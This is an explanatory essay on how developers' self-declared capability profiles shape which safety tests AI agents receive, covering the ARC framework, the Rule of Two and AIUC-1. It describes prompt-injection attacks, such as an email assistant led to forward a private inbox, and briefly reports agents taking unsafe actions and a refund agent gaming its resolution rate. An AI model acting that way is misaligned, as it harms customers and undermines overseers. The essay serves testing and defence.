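# Self-declared capability profiles as a basis for choosing AI safety tests

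## What is a self-declared capability profile, and what depends on it?

A capability profile is a structured description of what an AI system can do and access: its tools, permissions, data, autonomy and setting. A profile is self-declared when the system's developer or deployer supplies it and the tester takes it as given. Some certification schemes, government frameworks and laws rely on such descriptions to decide which safety tests a system needs. This saves a lot of work, since software that only summarises meeting notes hardly needs the tests suited to software that can log in to the company's bank account. But errors in the profile carry over into the choice of tests, and testers can't tell from clean results whether the developer left something out.

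In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an electricity supplier wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails about their bills. Before testing starts, the developer states on a form that the agent can search the supplier's help pages, read customers' account records (names, addresses and payment histories), and draft replies, which a member of staff sends. Based on these answers, the tester decides to check whether the agent gets tariffs right, whether one customer can get the agent to reveal another customer's details, and whether instructions hidden in an incoming email can take control of it. The tester does not check whether someone could trick the agent into paying out refunds, because nobody has mentioned refunds.

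Real testing can start in a similar way. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations that had AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each organisation named the risks that mattered most to it, and the outside firms then tested for a selection of them. One application was a customer-service chatbot that the company Fourtitude offers to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia. Fourtitude was worried about content that might offend Malaysian religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, so the testing firm AIDX wrote hostile prompts on those subjects. Fourtitude's list of concerns shaped what AIDX tested for, as an inventory of tools and accounts would have. The pilot has since become a standing programme, which the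 OECD dates from July 2025.

A *model* is a trained program that takes in text (and often images) and generates a response. An *AI system* is the model together with everything a developer has put around it, such as instructions, stored memory, connections to data, and controls. The term *agent* has no agreed definition, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as commonly able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Tools* are the connections through which an agent acts on other systems, for instance by writing to a database or making a payment. *Permissions* limit what an agent may do with each tool, so one agent may only read a database while another may also alter it.

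An *evaluation* is any structured test of how a model or system behaves. Many evaluations are *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm, and they can change tactics as they go.

### Access and skill

People in this field use "capability" to mean either access, which is what the system is permitted and technically able to reach, or skill, which is what the underlying model can do with that access. IMDA gives "capabilities" as another name for an agent's action-space, which its tools and permissions determine, so there the word mostly means access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves "capabilities" for what is inherent in the system and uses "affordances" for the resources and opportunities around it, such as an internet connection or the means to run code.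 On that account, affordances help determine how close a system comes to the limit of its skill in a given setting.

The difference matters for self-declaration because a developer learns about the two in different ways. An agent's access is mostly already recorded. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, sorts what an agent can affect into nine kinds of resource: files, the command line, the network, browser sessions, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, memory stores and physical devices. A developer can find out which of these an agent can touch by reading configuration files and account settings, though this may be tedious in a large company.

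A configuration file doesn't show how skilled a model is. Someone has to test the model on hard tasks, and a poor result may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. Yet an agent's safety can depend heavily on its skill. The benchmark WASP plants malicious instructions in web pages and records whether web agents follow them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, and that WASP's creators attribute much of the remaining safety to "security by incompetence", meaning that the agents began to follow the attacker's instructions but weren't good enough to finish. Giving the same agents a better model would leave their list of tools unchanged but could make them considerably more dangerous.

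### From declaration to certificate

A regime of this kind has four steps. First, someone writes the profile. Second, a scoping rule turns the profile into a list of tests or requirements. This rule may be a formal table or just a tester's judgement. Third, someone runs the tests. Fourth, someone issues a result, which may be a private report, a public score or a certificate.

Different parties can take each step, or one firm can take several. In the Singapore pilot, the organisation behind each application named the risks, and the rules required an outside party to do the testing. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results. Under the certification standard AIUC-1, the company behind the standard, AIUC, helps the applicant find and close gaps and then runs the technical tests itself, before a final certification audit (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1?*). In a submission to the Financial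 Stability Board, AIUC has argued that functionally independent people should review high-risk uses of AI, with outside assessors where an institution lacks the competence or independence. AIUC has a commercial interest in that advice. Independent testing also does little to make a profile more reliable if the applicant wrote it alone. Intercom, which sells customer-service agents, presents its AIUC-1 certificate to customers as a mark of trust. When tests are chosen from a profile, customers who trust the certificate are also trusting the profile.

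A little notation makes the dependence exact. Let *d* be the declared profile and *p* the true one, and let *T* be the scoping rule, so that *T(d)* is the set of tests the rule selects for the declared profile and *T(p)* the set it would have selected for the true one. The missed tests are those in *T(p)* but not in *T(d)*:

*M = T(p) \ T(d)*

Suppose the electricity supplier's agent logs in to the billing system with an account that can also issue refunds, and a manager has let it send routine replies without review.

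| | Declared profile *d* | True profile *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Can read | Can read |
| Billing system | Can read | Can read and issue refunds |
| Outgoing email | Staff send every reply | Agent sends routine replies itself |
| Tests selected | Accuracy; data leakage; hidden instructions | The same three, plus unauthorised refunds and harmful messages sent without review |

Here *M* contains two tests. The second row of the profile understates access to money, and the third overstates a control. Overstating a control is just as harmful, because a scoping rule can drop tests when an answer is reassuring as easily as it adds them when an answer is alarming. Some errors are harmless. If the developer's only mistake is forgetting to list a second set of public help pages, and the rule attaches no test to such pages, then *M* is empty even though *d* and *p* differ.

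*M* also depends on the rule, and a poor rule can omit necessary tests even when the profile is perfect. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes cases in which two capabilities together produce a third that neither gives alone. For example, an agent that can read private records and send email to any address can leak those records, but a rule that is applied to each line of the profile separately may never select a test for the combination. Such a test is missing from both *T(p)* and *T(d)*, so it does not count towards *M*, and better declarations would not cause it to be selected.

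### Why anyone chooses tests this way

The main reason is the amount of work testing takes. Many of the Singapore tests took 50 to 100 hours of combined effort over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers still managed only a few hundred test cases each. In a guest article in the same report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts per category of risk. That estimate is too low, because if the prompts are independent, 10,000 of them give only about a 63% chance of seeing such a failure even once, and 99.99% confidence takes roughly 92,000. Nobody will run that many prompts for every conceivable risk in every chatbot. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, says reasonable coverage of what agents do would take "immense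 effort". Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, call a tailored, in-depth risk assessment of every agent system unsustainable in the long run.

Much of that effort would also be wasted, since many risks do not arise in many systems. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) uses the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. It identifies inaccuracy and bias as concerns, but suggests that data leakage and hostile prompts could matter less because only people inside the organisation use the chatbot. The company CREX, whose software turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into carbon reports, kept leakage on its list because the software handles confidential business data, and added manipulation by anyone who wanted a report of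 zero emissions. Both lists are sensible, but in the medical case a single declared fact, that the chatbot is for internal use, lowers the priority of two whole families of tests.

The people who built a system also know how its parts connect, while an outsider has to guess where the weak points are. When the firm Advai red-teamed a fact-checking service called Checkmate, it knew how each step of the service connected to the next and used that to improve its attacks. A tester who, to stay independent, refused all information from the developer would probably run worse tests.

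These are good reasons to use a profile to decide where to concentrate testing, but much weaker reasons to skip testing where the profile shows no risk. IMDA advises a small set of simple tests even for risks that do not look material, such as leakage from an internal application. These tests take little effort and offer some protection if the profile is inaccurate, but they reliably catch only fairly common failures. A set of 300 prompts has about a three-in-four chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand prompts.

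### The same model with different tools

Li and colleagues give reasons to doubt that one thorough test of a model would be enough for every product built on it. They classified 40 benchmarks of agent safety on six axes. One axis, which they call the capability envelope, describes what the agent is allowed to do during the evaluation. It ranges from only writing text, to using a fixed set of tools, to using an open or extensible set that includes running code, to planning over many steps with a memory that persists between sessions.

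Each added capability makes new kinds of failure possible. A system that only writes text can write something harmful, but a filter can still catch it. If the system can also send email or delete files, it may do harm before anyone sees it. If it has persistent memory, an attacker can plant a false note that changes what it does a week later. During long tasks, it can silently lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting" when it summarises a full memory. A tester who assumes the system only writes text has no reason to look for these additional failures.

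Models that behave well in text also don't reliably behave well when they act. Li and colleagues cite SafePro, a benchmark of 275 professional tasks, on which most models behaved unsafely around half the time or more. The models could often recognise unsafe actions but took them anyway when working as agents. Adding safety instructions lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10%.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models through four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the rankings match and near 0 when they have nothing in common, was 0.10. This suggests that the choice of tests can decide which model looks safe. The result does not isolate the effect of tools, because the benchmarks also differ in where the attack comes from and how they score the answers, and only one grants open tools. Of the 40 benchmarks, 26 grant only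 a fixed set of tools and 13 go further, so testers have fewer ready-made tests to choose from when a developer declares open-ended access.

### Four causes of a gap

A declared profile can differ from the true one because the developer withheld something, misunderstood it, did not know about it, or declared it correctly before it changed.

Companies can withhold information without being dishonest. In five of the Singapore cases, confidentiality, privacy or security constraints hindered testing. Such constraints limited testers' access to test data, the instructions behind an application and even the application itself. A company may have a good reason to leave an internal system off a form that outsiders will read, but the same tests are missed whether or not it meant to deceive.

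Misunderstanding often comes from describing a tool by its name rather than by what it allows. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a single connection to GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, which can let an agent read proposed changes and also commit its own. The answer "GitHub access" would be true of an agent with either ability. The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard. IMDA notes that these can take any action a person could take with the same computer and browser, so a list of their tools may have one entry and reveal almost nothing about what they can do.

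The gaps in a developer's knowledge are mostly about the model's skills. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes how models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Developers can also be unaware of what a model has access to. Fourtitude builds its chatbot for other organisations to deploy, and in an arrangement like that the builder may never learn which accounts a client has connected, while the client may know little about the model. Either could make mistakes on the form even when filling it in in good faith.

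Careful form-filling does least to prevent the errors that arise when a system changes after its profile is written. Grogan (2025) argues in *AgentFacts* that static profiles go out of date quickly because an agent's capabilities and permissions keep changing, and proposes that each entry carry an expiry date. Grogan is promoting a rival system of independently verified profiles, but the point doesn't depend on that system. The hospital that declared its chatbot internal might open it to patients a year later, and the two families of tests that mattered less at the start would then matter a great deal. The electricity supplier might switch to a newer model. Its developer could reread the form, find every answer about tools, accounts and data still correct, and see no reason to call the tester back.

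## How is a profile turned into a list of tests?

The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) has published a scoping rule in enough detail to work through by hand. The rule is part of the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework of December 2025, which Khoo and colleagues designed for organisations that run too many agents to assess each one from scratch. ARC turns a description of a system into a list of risks, with controls for each risk (safeguards such as filters, logs and human approvals). Singapore's national framework for agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

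ARC selects risks and controls, and teams derive their tests from these. For example, a team that installs a filter against hostile prompts will want to test whether any get past it. A few of the controls are already tests, such as comparing the safety of several models before choosing one, but for most of them someone still has to design the test. LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue that links controls to pass-or-fail evaluations, covers 46 ARC risks but has no evaluations yet.

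### What the developer declares

ARC divides a system into components, design and capabilities. Components are a single agent's language model, tools, instructions and memory. Design covers how several agents work together, what each is allowed to do, and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions a system can take on its own, and ARC lists 13. Three are cognitive (planning, delegating work to other agents, and choosing tools). Seven involve interacting with people and other systems, from conversation and web search to making payments and operating a computer by mouse and keyboard. Three are operational (running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings).

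GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework* defines a capability as an action together with the tool or resource that makes it possible. An agent that can access a command line but has no permission to run commands therefore lacks the capability to execute code. Because capability in ARC depends mostly on access, a developer who misreads one permission setting may leave a whole capability out of the profile. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* treats a multi-agent system as having a capability if any one of its agents has it.

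Khoo and colleagues recommend that organisations provide "simple forms or checklists for developers to declare system capabilities", along with the relevant risks and controls. They also recommend that a central governance team validate and audit the answers, but do not explain how. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests templates with drop-down menus to save developers' time. Menus make answers easier to compare, but developers can't choose an action that isn't listed, so GovTech also advises organisations to add capabilities from their own field. A manufacturer might add control of physical equipment.

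### From capabilities to risks

Each risk in ARC combines an element of the system with a failure mode and a resulting harm. ARC has three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an attacker manipulates it, or a tool or resource breaks down. GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* illustrates the first with a customer-service agent that issues a refund for every complaint in order to raise the share of cases it resolves. The harms, which ARC calls hazards, fall into nine categories, four about security (such as data breaches) and five about safety (such as hateful content or danger to users).

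Twenty elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 possible combinations. Many make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues advise keeping only risks that research or real cases support. The resulting reference list, GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register*, has 46 risks and 88 controls. According to the paper's appendix, 18 of the risks come from components and design, so they apply to every system. The other 28 come from particular capabilities and apply only if the developer declares those capabilities.

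Only one of the 46 risks is directly about the model's skill, and it applies to models too weak to follow instructions or notice danger. Switching to a more skilled model would therefore add nothing to the list.

The organisation then scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood. On GovTech's scales, an impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 or minor, reversible harm to people, and 5 means a loss of more than $1 million, major irreversible harm or criminal liability. A likelihood of 1 means the failure would take an extraordinary attacker or a very unlikely combination of events, and 5 means it happens regularly in similar systems. Developers need to add controls only for risks that reach a *relevance threshold*, which the organisation sets according to how much risk it will accept. The controls come in three levels. Teams must adopt the most basic ones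 as they stand, should adopt or adapt the standard ones, and need the rest only for high-risk systems.

### Two worked examples

Khoo and colleagues apply ARC to two hypothetical systems. One, the *Researcher*, takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches the web and writes a report. It has three declared capabilities: planning, conversation, and internet access. Khoo and colleagues count 38 applicable risks. With a threshold of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these require 17 controls. One of the 10 is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, in this case a web page. It scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done this to real systems and need no special access.

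The *Vibe Coder* builds simple web applications for people who can't program. It writes and runs the code, shows the user a preview, and deploys the result to a staging environment, a copy of the live system used for testing. It has seven declared capabilities: the Researcher's three, plus choosing tools, running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings. The paper counts 48 applicable risks and keeps 25. More risks remain partly because the company in this example is more cautious and sets its threshold at 3 for both scores.

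These totals do not match the paper's own appendices. The register has only 46 risks, so no system can have 48, and two of the ten risk numbers that the paper gives for the Researcher are not in it. Counting from the register gives lower totals:

| Source of the risks | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Components and design | 18 | 18 |
| Planning | 2 | 2 |
| Conversation | 6 | 6 |
| Internet access | 2 | 2 |
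| Choosing tools | – | 1 |
| Running code | – | 2 |
| Managing files and data | – | 4 |
| Changing system settings | – | 2 |
| **Total** | **28** | **37** |

The paper also says that the Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as the Researcher. That would mean 20 and 10, close to the 19 and 10 in the table. The higher totals therefore probably come from an earlier draft with ten more risks under components and design.

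Another appendix scores the Researcher's risks one by one and keeps nine. It also scores one risk twice and omits another, in which agents reinforce each other's errors until their behaviour runs out of control. The paper's own rule assigns that risk to the Researcher, so it was missed even though the profile was correct.

The table of controls has a similar problem, since many of its entries seem to be shifted by one line. It lists a method for reducing hallucinations beside the risk of repeating personal information, and it lists the control that detects and removes personal information beside controversial content. A developer who declared everything accurately and then followed the table as printed would add the wrong safeguard, and presumably test it too.

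### Leaving out one capability

Suppose the Vibe Coder's developer leaves code execution off the form. Two risks disappear from the list:

- the agent writes or runs code that is poor or doesn't work;
- the agent writes or runs code that is vulnerable or malicious.

The controls for these risks drop out too, because no other risk in the register requires them. They include running generated code in isolation with network access blocked, reviewing it before it runs, scanning it for known vulnerabilities, and keeping a list of forbidden commands.

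The number of risks falls only from 37 to 35, and the tester would still consider deleted files, hostile web pages and misconfigured systems. But a product built to write code would go through assessment without anyone asking whether its code is safe. So the number of missing risks is a poor guide to how much an omission matters.

A developer is unlikely to forget that the Vibe Coder runs code, but might overlook code execution in the Researcher if its search tool could also run short scripts to draw charts. The developer might think of the tool as "search" and tick only internet access.

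### Facts that enter through the scores

ARC depends on what the developer reports for more than the list of capabilities. Of the 28 assessments in the Researcher's appendix, 19 end with the risk being dropped, often because of a reassuring fact about the system. Malicious tools score low partly because each request runs in an isolated container. False information in the agent's memory scores 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, on the grounds that only an authorised owner can change the memory. If the agent in fact saved notes from web pages, the likelihood might well be 4, and the risk would pass the threshold.

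The threshold itself makes surprisingly little difference here. GovTech gives three sample thresholds for organisations with different attitudes to risk, and applying each of them to the Researcher's scores gives almost the same result:

| Type of organisation | Rule for keeping a risk | Researcher's risks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, bank or government body | Impact and likelihood both at least 3, or impact at least 4 | 9 |
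| Online shop or software company | Impact and likelihood both at least 3 | 9 |
| Early-stage startup | Impact at least 4 and likelihood at least 3, or impact 5 | 8 |

Most of the scores are well above or well below all three thresholds, so a governance team would do better to check the developer's scores than to debate the threshold at length.

Thresholds can matter more in other cases. The Vibe Coder's risk of deleting a database scores 3 for impact, because the application never leaves the staging environment, and 4 for likelihood, because a similar tool has done it. The startup's rule would drop this risk. If someone connected the Vibe Coder to a live database, the impact score would probably rise to 4 or more and the rule would keep the risk, even though the list of capabilities would be unchanged.

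Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated ARC empirically. Research or real cases support each risk in the register, but there is no evidence on how often different assessors would give the same system the same scores, or how many serious failures would fall below the threshold.

### When only staff use the system

IMDA's Starter Kit is simpler. It covers applications that generate text and leaves agents to later versions. It addresses five risks: inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. An organisation first decides which risks are relevant, how much to test for each, and what score counts as a pass. It then runs the tests and assesses the results. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries.

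The risk-selection step relies on judgement about the setting. In IMDA's example, leakage and hostile prompts may matter less for the medical chatbot because only hospital staff use it. Restricting access stops outsiders from typing hostile prompts, but hostile text can also reach the chatbot through the material it reads, and IMDA treats these indirect attacks as a separate thing to test. If the patients' histories include letters from other clinics, or forms that patients complete themselves, an outsider can put text in front of the chatbot without logging in.

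The argument about leakage is even weaker. Hospital staff don't have the right to see every record, and a clerk might use the chatbot to look up a colleague's psychiatric history. Whether leakage matters depends at least as much on how sensitive the data is as on who the users are.

A fact-checking system that GovTech Singapore built for its own use supports both objections. Its six agents break a text into claims and check them against the web and an internal database. GovTech scored 35 risks for the system and kept six. The risks of offensive content, controversial content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine scored low partly because the system was for internal use. Internal use did not lower the scores for prompt injection. Four of the six risks that GovTech kept involved hostile instructions, which could arrive through web pages or files whoever the users were. The risk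 of exposing personal data from the database got the lowest possible score, but only because such databases usually contain public information. That reason would not apply to patients' histories.

Even the three lower scores rest on a loose description of the tool. GovTech twice describes it as "largely" for internal use, and the third time omits "largely". That difference could determine whether the risk of unqualified advice passes the threshold. GovTech scored this risk 2 for impact and 3 for likelihood, whereas Khoo and colleagues gave it 4 and 4 for the Researcher, whose users are likely to trust what they read. With those scores, the fact-checker's risk would have passed the threshold too.

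These gaps strengthen the case for IMDA's advice to run a few simple tests even where a risk looks minor. Khoo and colleagues note that tools which don't screen their inputs are vulnerable to even simple injection attacks, so a short test can catch the worst cases. A leakage test is harder to run without a good profile, because what can leak depends on which sensitive data the application can reach. Testers who don't know that a chatbot can read staff salaries, for example, won't try to extract them. For the same reason, IMDA recommends a public benchmark for undesirable content but none for leakage.

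### Rules that look at combinations

ARC ties each risk to a single element of the system. Khoo and colleagues mention risks that arise when two or more capabilities interact, but leave them to a final review of *residual risk*, meaning whatever risk remains once the controls are in place. If *t(x)* is the set of tests for a single entry *x*, a rule of this kind selects

*T(d) = ⋃ t(x)*, for every entry *x* in *d*.

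A rule that takes account of combinations adds tests *t(S)* for sets of entries *S*:

*T(d) = ⋃ t(x) ∪ ⋃ t(S)*, for every entry *x* and every combination *S* in *d*.

ARC's 13 capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, far too many to write a separate test for each. A practical rule has to pick the few combinations that matter most.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) picks out one. It builds on a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about what he called the "lethal trifecta". Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

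- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message containing instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them. The attack works because the assistant reads mail from strangers (A), has access to the inbox (B) and can send messages (C). Removing any one of these stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

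Meta wrote this as a rule for designing agents, but it can also be used to decide what to test. If a profile shows all three properties, the tester should try to carry out the full attack. If it shows two, the most useful test is to check whether the agent really lacks the third.

The electricity supplier's agent shows how much can depend on one answer. It reads emails from anyone (A) and has access to customers' records (B). According to its declared profile, it can't send or change anything itself (C), so it appears to comply with the rule. But its unreviewed replies and its refund permission each give it C, and Meta considers the combination of all three too dangerous to leave unsupervised. Correcting only the answer about email would reveal this.

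Broad properties can also make a rule less sensitive to omissions from a profile. The Vibe Coder can read the web, work with databases and system settings, and change files. Leaving code execution off its profile would not change its status under the Rule of Two, because its other capabilities already give it all three properties. An omission matters most when the missing capability is the only one that provides a property.

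To apply the rule, a tester also needs to know when an agent has each property. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it loses the ability to communicate when it makes the switch. A form with one box per capability would show all three properties whether or not the switch worked, so it would make an agent with a working switch look more dangerous than it is.

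Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or less severe effects of prompt injection, and that a person may approve an action without reading it. An agent with only two of the properties could still refund the wrong customer, even without an attacker. A combination rule can therefore only supplement the tests for individual capabilities.

### From a written description to an attack

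A tester needs more detail from the profile to turn a selected risk into an attack. To write a prompt-injection test for the electricity supplier, the tester needs to know where hostile text can enter, what an attacker would want, and how the agent could deliver it. According to the declared profile, hostile text can enter through incoming emails, an attacker would want customers' records, and the agent could deliver them only in a draft that a member of staff will read before sending. The tester might therefore write an email asking the agent to include another customer's address in its draft, but would have no reason to write one asking for a refund. A program that generated attacks from the same description would be limited in the same way, however many variations it produced.

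Software can already automate the earlier steps. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) describes a web tool that applies ARC to a system from either a guided form or a link to its public code. The form covers the system's purpose, tools, data sensitivity and human oversight. A language model turns the answers or code into a description, and the user checks it. Another model call selects the capabilities that seem to apply, and the user can correct the selection. The tool then looks up the corresponding risks in the register. A more capable model proposes scores and explains them, and the user sets the threshold. The tool produces a report on risks and controls but does not generate attacks or run tests.

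Starting from the code may reveal a connection that the developer forgot to mention. But the tool reads files selectively, giving priority to certain file types and to references to things such as databases. It may also miss permissions that an administrator has set elsewhere, such as the refund permission on the supplier's billing account. Meta suggests attaching the description to the tools instead. Developers would still provide it, by labelling tool calls with their Rule of Two properties, and software could then allow an action, block it or ask for approval.

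Foo and colleagues tested ARCvisor in a small pilot with governance and engineering staff from their own organisation, who used it on real systems being considered for deployment. Participants rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5 on average, and all said it at least halved the time an assessment took. One participant noticed that it missed a capability of his system. The others reported no missing capabilities, but they were judging the tool against what they already knew about their systems.

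## What do certification schemes for AI agents ask developers to declare?

An ARC assessment is mainly for the organisation that carries it out, whereas a certificate is for outsiders, usually companies deciding whether to buy an agent. Few of these outsiders see the answers that shaped the tests. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a certification standard written specifically for agents. Under other schemes that buyers rely on, a company describes its service, its safeguards or its management of AI, which reveals less about what any one agent can do.

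### The requirements of AIUC-1

AIUC included its July 2026 release of the standard with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The release has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limiting the data an agent can reach; keeping customers' data apart |
| B. Security | 10 | Testing against hostile inputs; preventing unauthorised actions |
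| C. Safety | 12 | Preventing harmful or off-topic answers |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Preventing invented facts; restricting unsafe use of tools |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures; approval of changes; activity logs |
| F. Society | 2 | Preventing help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, invented facts, tool use, and any other risks the company has identified. Most of the other requirements concern policies, safeguards and records, for which the company gives evidence to an auditor.

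Some requirements are optional, including those on flagging risky outputs for human review, letting users intervene, and running a quality management system. Within each requirement, AIUC separates controls that a company should have from those it may have. Human approval for sensitive tool operations is a control it may have, so two payment agents could hold the same certificate even if a person approves every large transfer for only one of them.

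The closest thing in AIUC-1 to a published capability profile is the "agent card", which lists an agent's capabilities, tools and permissions. Publishing these cards is optional under the data access requirement, so a company can be certified without doing so. Its customers then have to find out in some other way what the certificate covers.

### What the vendor decides

The vendor first chooses which agents to submit. Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, writes that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. This is sensible, but a vendor that mainly wants a certificate to show customers has a reason to start with an agent that will pass easily.

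The vendor also describes what the chosen agent can do. AIUC says it scopes assessments by capabilities, architecture and deployment context. According to a wiki page titled *AIUC-1*, the update for the first quarter of 2026 added a "capability-specific scoping questionnaire". The answers help decide which requirements apply, as ARC's list of 13 capabilities does.

AIUC-1 also requires the company to write a *risk taxonomy*, a list of the kinds of harm its agent could cause, with a severity for each. This taxonomy determines the scope of four of the six outside tests, those for off-topic outputs, invented facts, tool use and company-identified risks. If the electricity supplier's developer had not thought of refunds, refunds would probably be missing from both the questionnaire and the taxonomy. AIUC runs the tests and can presumably add attacks of its own, but the paperwork would give it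 no reason to add one involving refunds.

AIUC's submission uses the example of an unauthorised refund. The company would show how it has configured the agent's tools, what limits it has set on transactions, and what records it keeps of tool use. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions. This process could catch the supplier's mistake, since an auditor might notice from the configuration that the agent can issue refunds. However, the permission belongs to the account the agent uses to log in to the billing system. The agent's own settings might show only that it connects to billing, and the auditor would have to check the billing system to see what the account can do.

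Declaring more does not always lead to a stricter test. If the developer lists refunds of any size among the agent's tasks, a mistaken refund of £5,000 is within the agent's permissions and counts as a failure only if the developer has also set a lower limit. AIUC-1 calls for transaction caps, but the requirement as reproduced gives no figure, so an auditor has to judge whether a cap is low enough to matter.

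For the model's most dangerous skills, the vendor submits test results from the company that made the underlying model. These results are the core evidence for both requirements in the Society domain, one on cyberattacks and the other on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small software company therefore doesn't have to run tests that it could not run well. But the results describe the model as its maker tested it, and the vendor may since have given it tools that make its skills more useful to an attacker.

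### An undeclared coding agent

Two requirements in the July 2026 release matter especially for agents that write code. B010 covers the security of the code itself, and A008 covers secrets, such as passwords and the access keys that programs use to log in to other services.

Lovable, whose coding agent builds software from a user's description, announced its AIUC-1 certificate a week after the standard's July release. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, writes that the company went through 75 agent risks and 51 requirements. The July release has 51 active requirements, so Lovable either worked through all of them, including the optional ones, or quoted the total for the standard.

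Nobody could sell Lovable's product without mentioning code. A reporting assistant is a harder case. Suppose that managers ask it questions about sales, and it answers by writing a short program, running it on the company's database and showing them a chart. It can also save the program as a small web page that colleagues can use. The vendor thinks of this as analytics and does not declare code generation. If the scoping rule then drops both requirements, these are some of the safeguards that nobody would check:

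| What could go wrong | Safeguard in B010 or A008 | Nearest requirement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone types a command into a search box on the page, and the database obeys it | Build database queries so that they treat what users type as data only | C006 on making outputs safe before users see them |
| The program downloads a malicious package whose name imitates a popular one | Check that packages exist and avoid known imitations | Optional scans of the vendor's own software |
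| The page shows one region's figures to staff from another | Use established login methods and check each user's rights | B007 on access to the AI system itself |
| The saved program contains the database password | Keep secrets out of generated files and scan for them | A004 on leaks of confidential information |

The remaining requirements overlap with the missing ones but mostly protect other things. B007, for example, would control who can use the assistant, but the page it wrote could still be open to everyone. Tests for hostile inputs and unsafe tool use would also remain, and a good tester might discover that the assistant runs programs.

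Only one of A008's three core controls deals with generated code. The other two deal with secrets that users paste into a conversation and with the safe storage of the keys an agent uses to reach other services. Any agent with connected accounts, including the supplier's billing agent, needs the storage control. Applying A008 only to declared coding agents would therefore leave some agents without a control they need, even if every declaration were accurate.

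Declaring code generation would not guarantee that the generated code is tested. B010 calls for safeguards, and none of the six testing requirements mentions generated code. A tester would have clear grounds to examine it only if the company had included insecure code in its risk taxonomy, so the vendor of the reporting assistant would need to mention code in both its capability declaration and its risk taxonomy.

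### Changes after the certificate

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the company's controls every year. In the meantime, the company itself must decide which changes need formal approval and name a person responsible for each (requirement E004). The requirement's examples are a different model, substantial changes to the agent's instructions, added or removed safeguards, changes to users' workflow, and a shift of 10% in evaluation scores.

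E004's examples of important changes do not include new tools or permissions. AIUC's broader advice to financial regulators lists ten groups of changes that should lead an institution to reassess an agent, including changes to its tools, connected systems, credentials, transaction authority, memory and autonomy. The list also includes the discovery of a new capability, even if nobody has altered the system. E004 allows for important changes beyond its examples, so a careful company could adopt the longer list. But a company that relied only on the examples could give the billing account permission to issue refunds and reasonably conclude that the model, instructions, safeguards and workflow had not changed.

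If that happens the day after a quarterly test, the agent could issue refunds for about three months before the next one. That test would cover refunds only if the company mentioned them or the tester checked for them. The annual audit is another chance to notice the change, but it could be up to a year away.

The standard also changes each quarter, so certificates issued a few months apart can be based on different requirements. AIUC recommends that institutions record which version of the criteria an assessor used, the configuration assessed, and the dates of testing. Without those details, a buyer can't tell whether the assessment of a vendor's coding agent included B010.

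### Who checks the vendor

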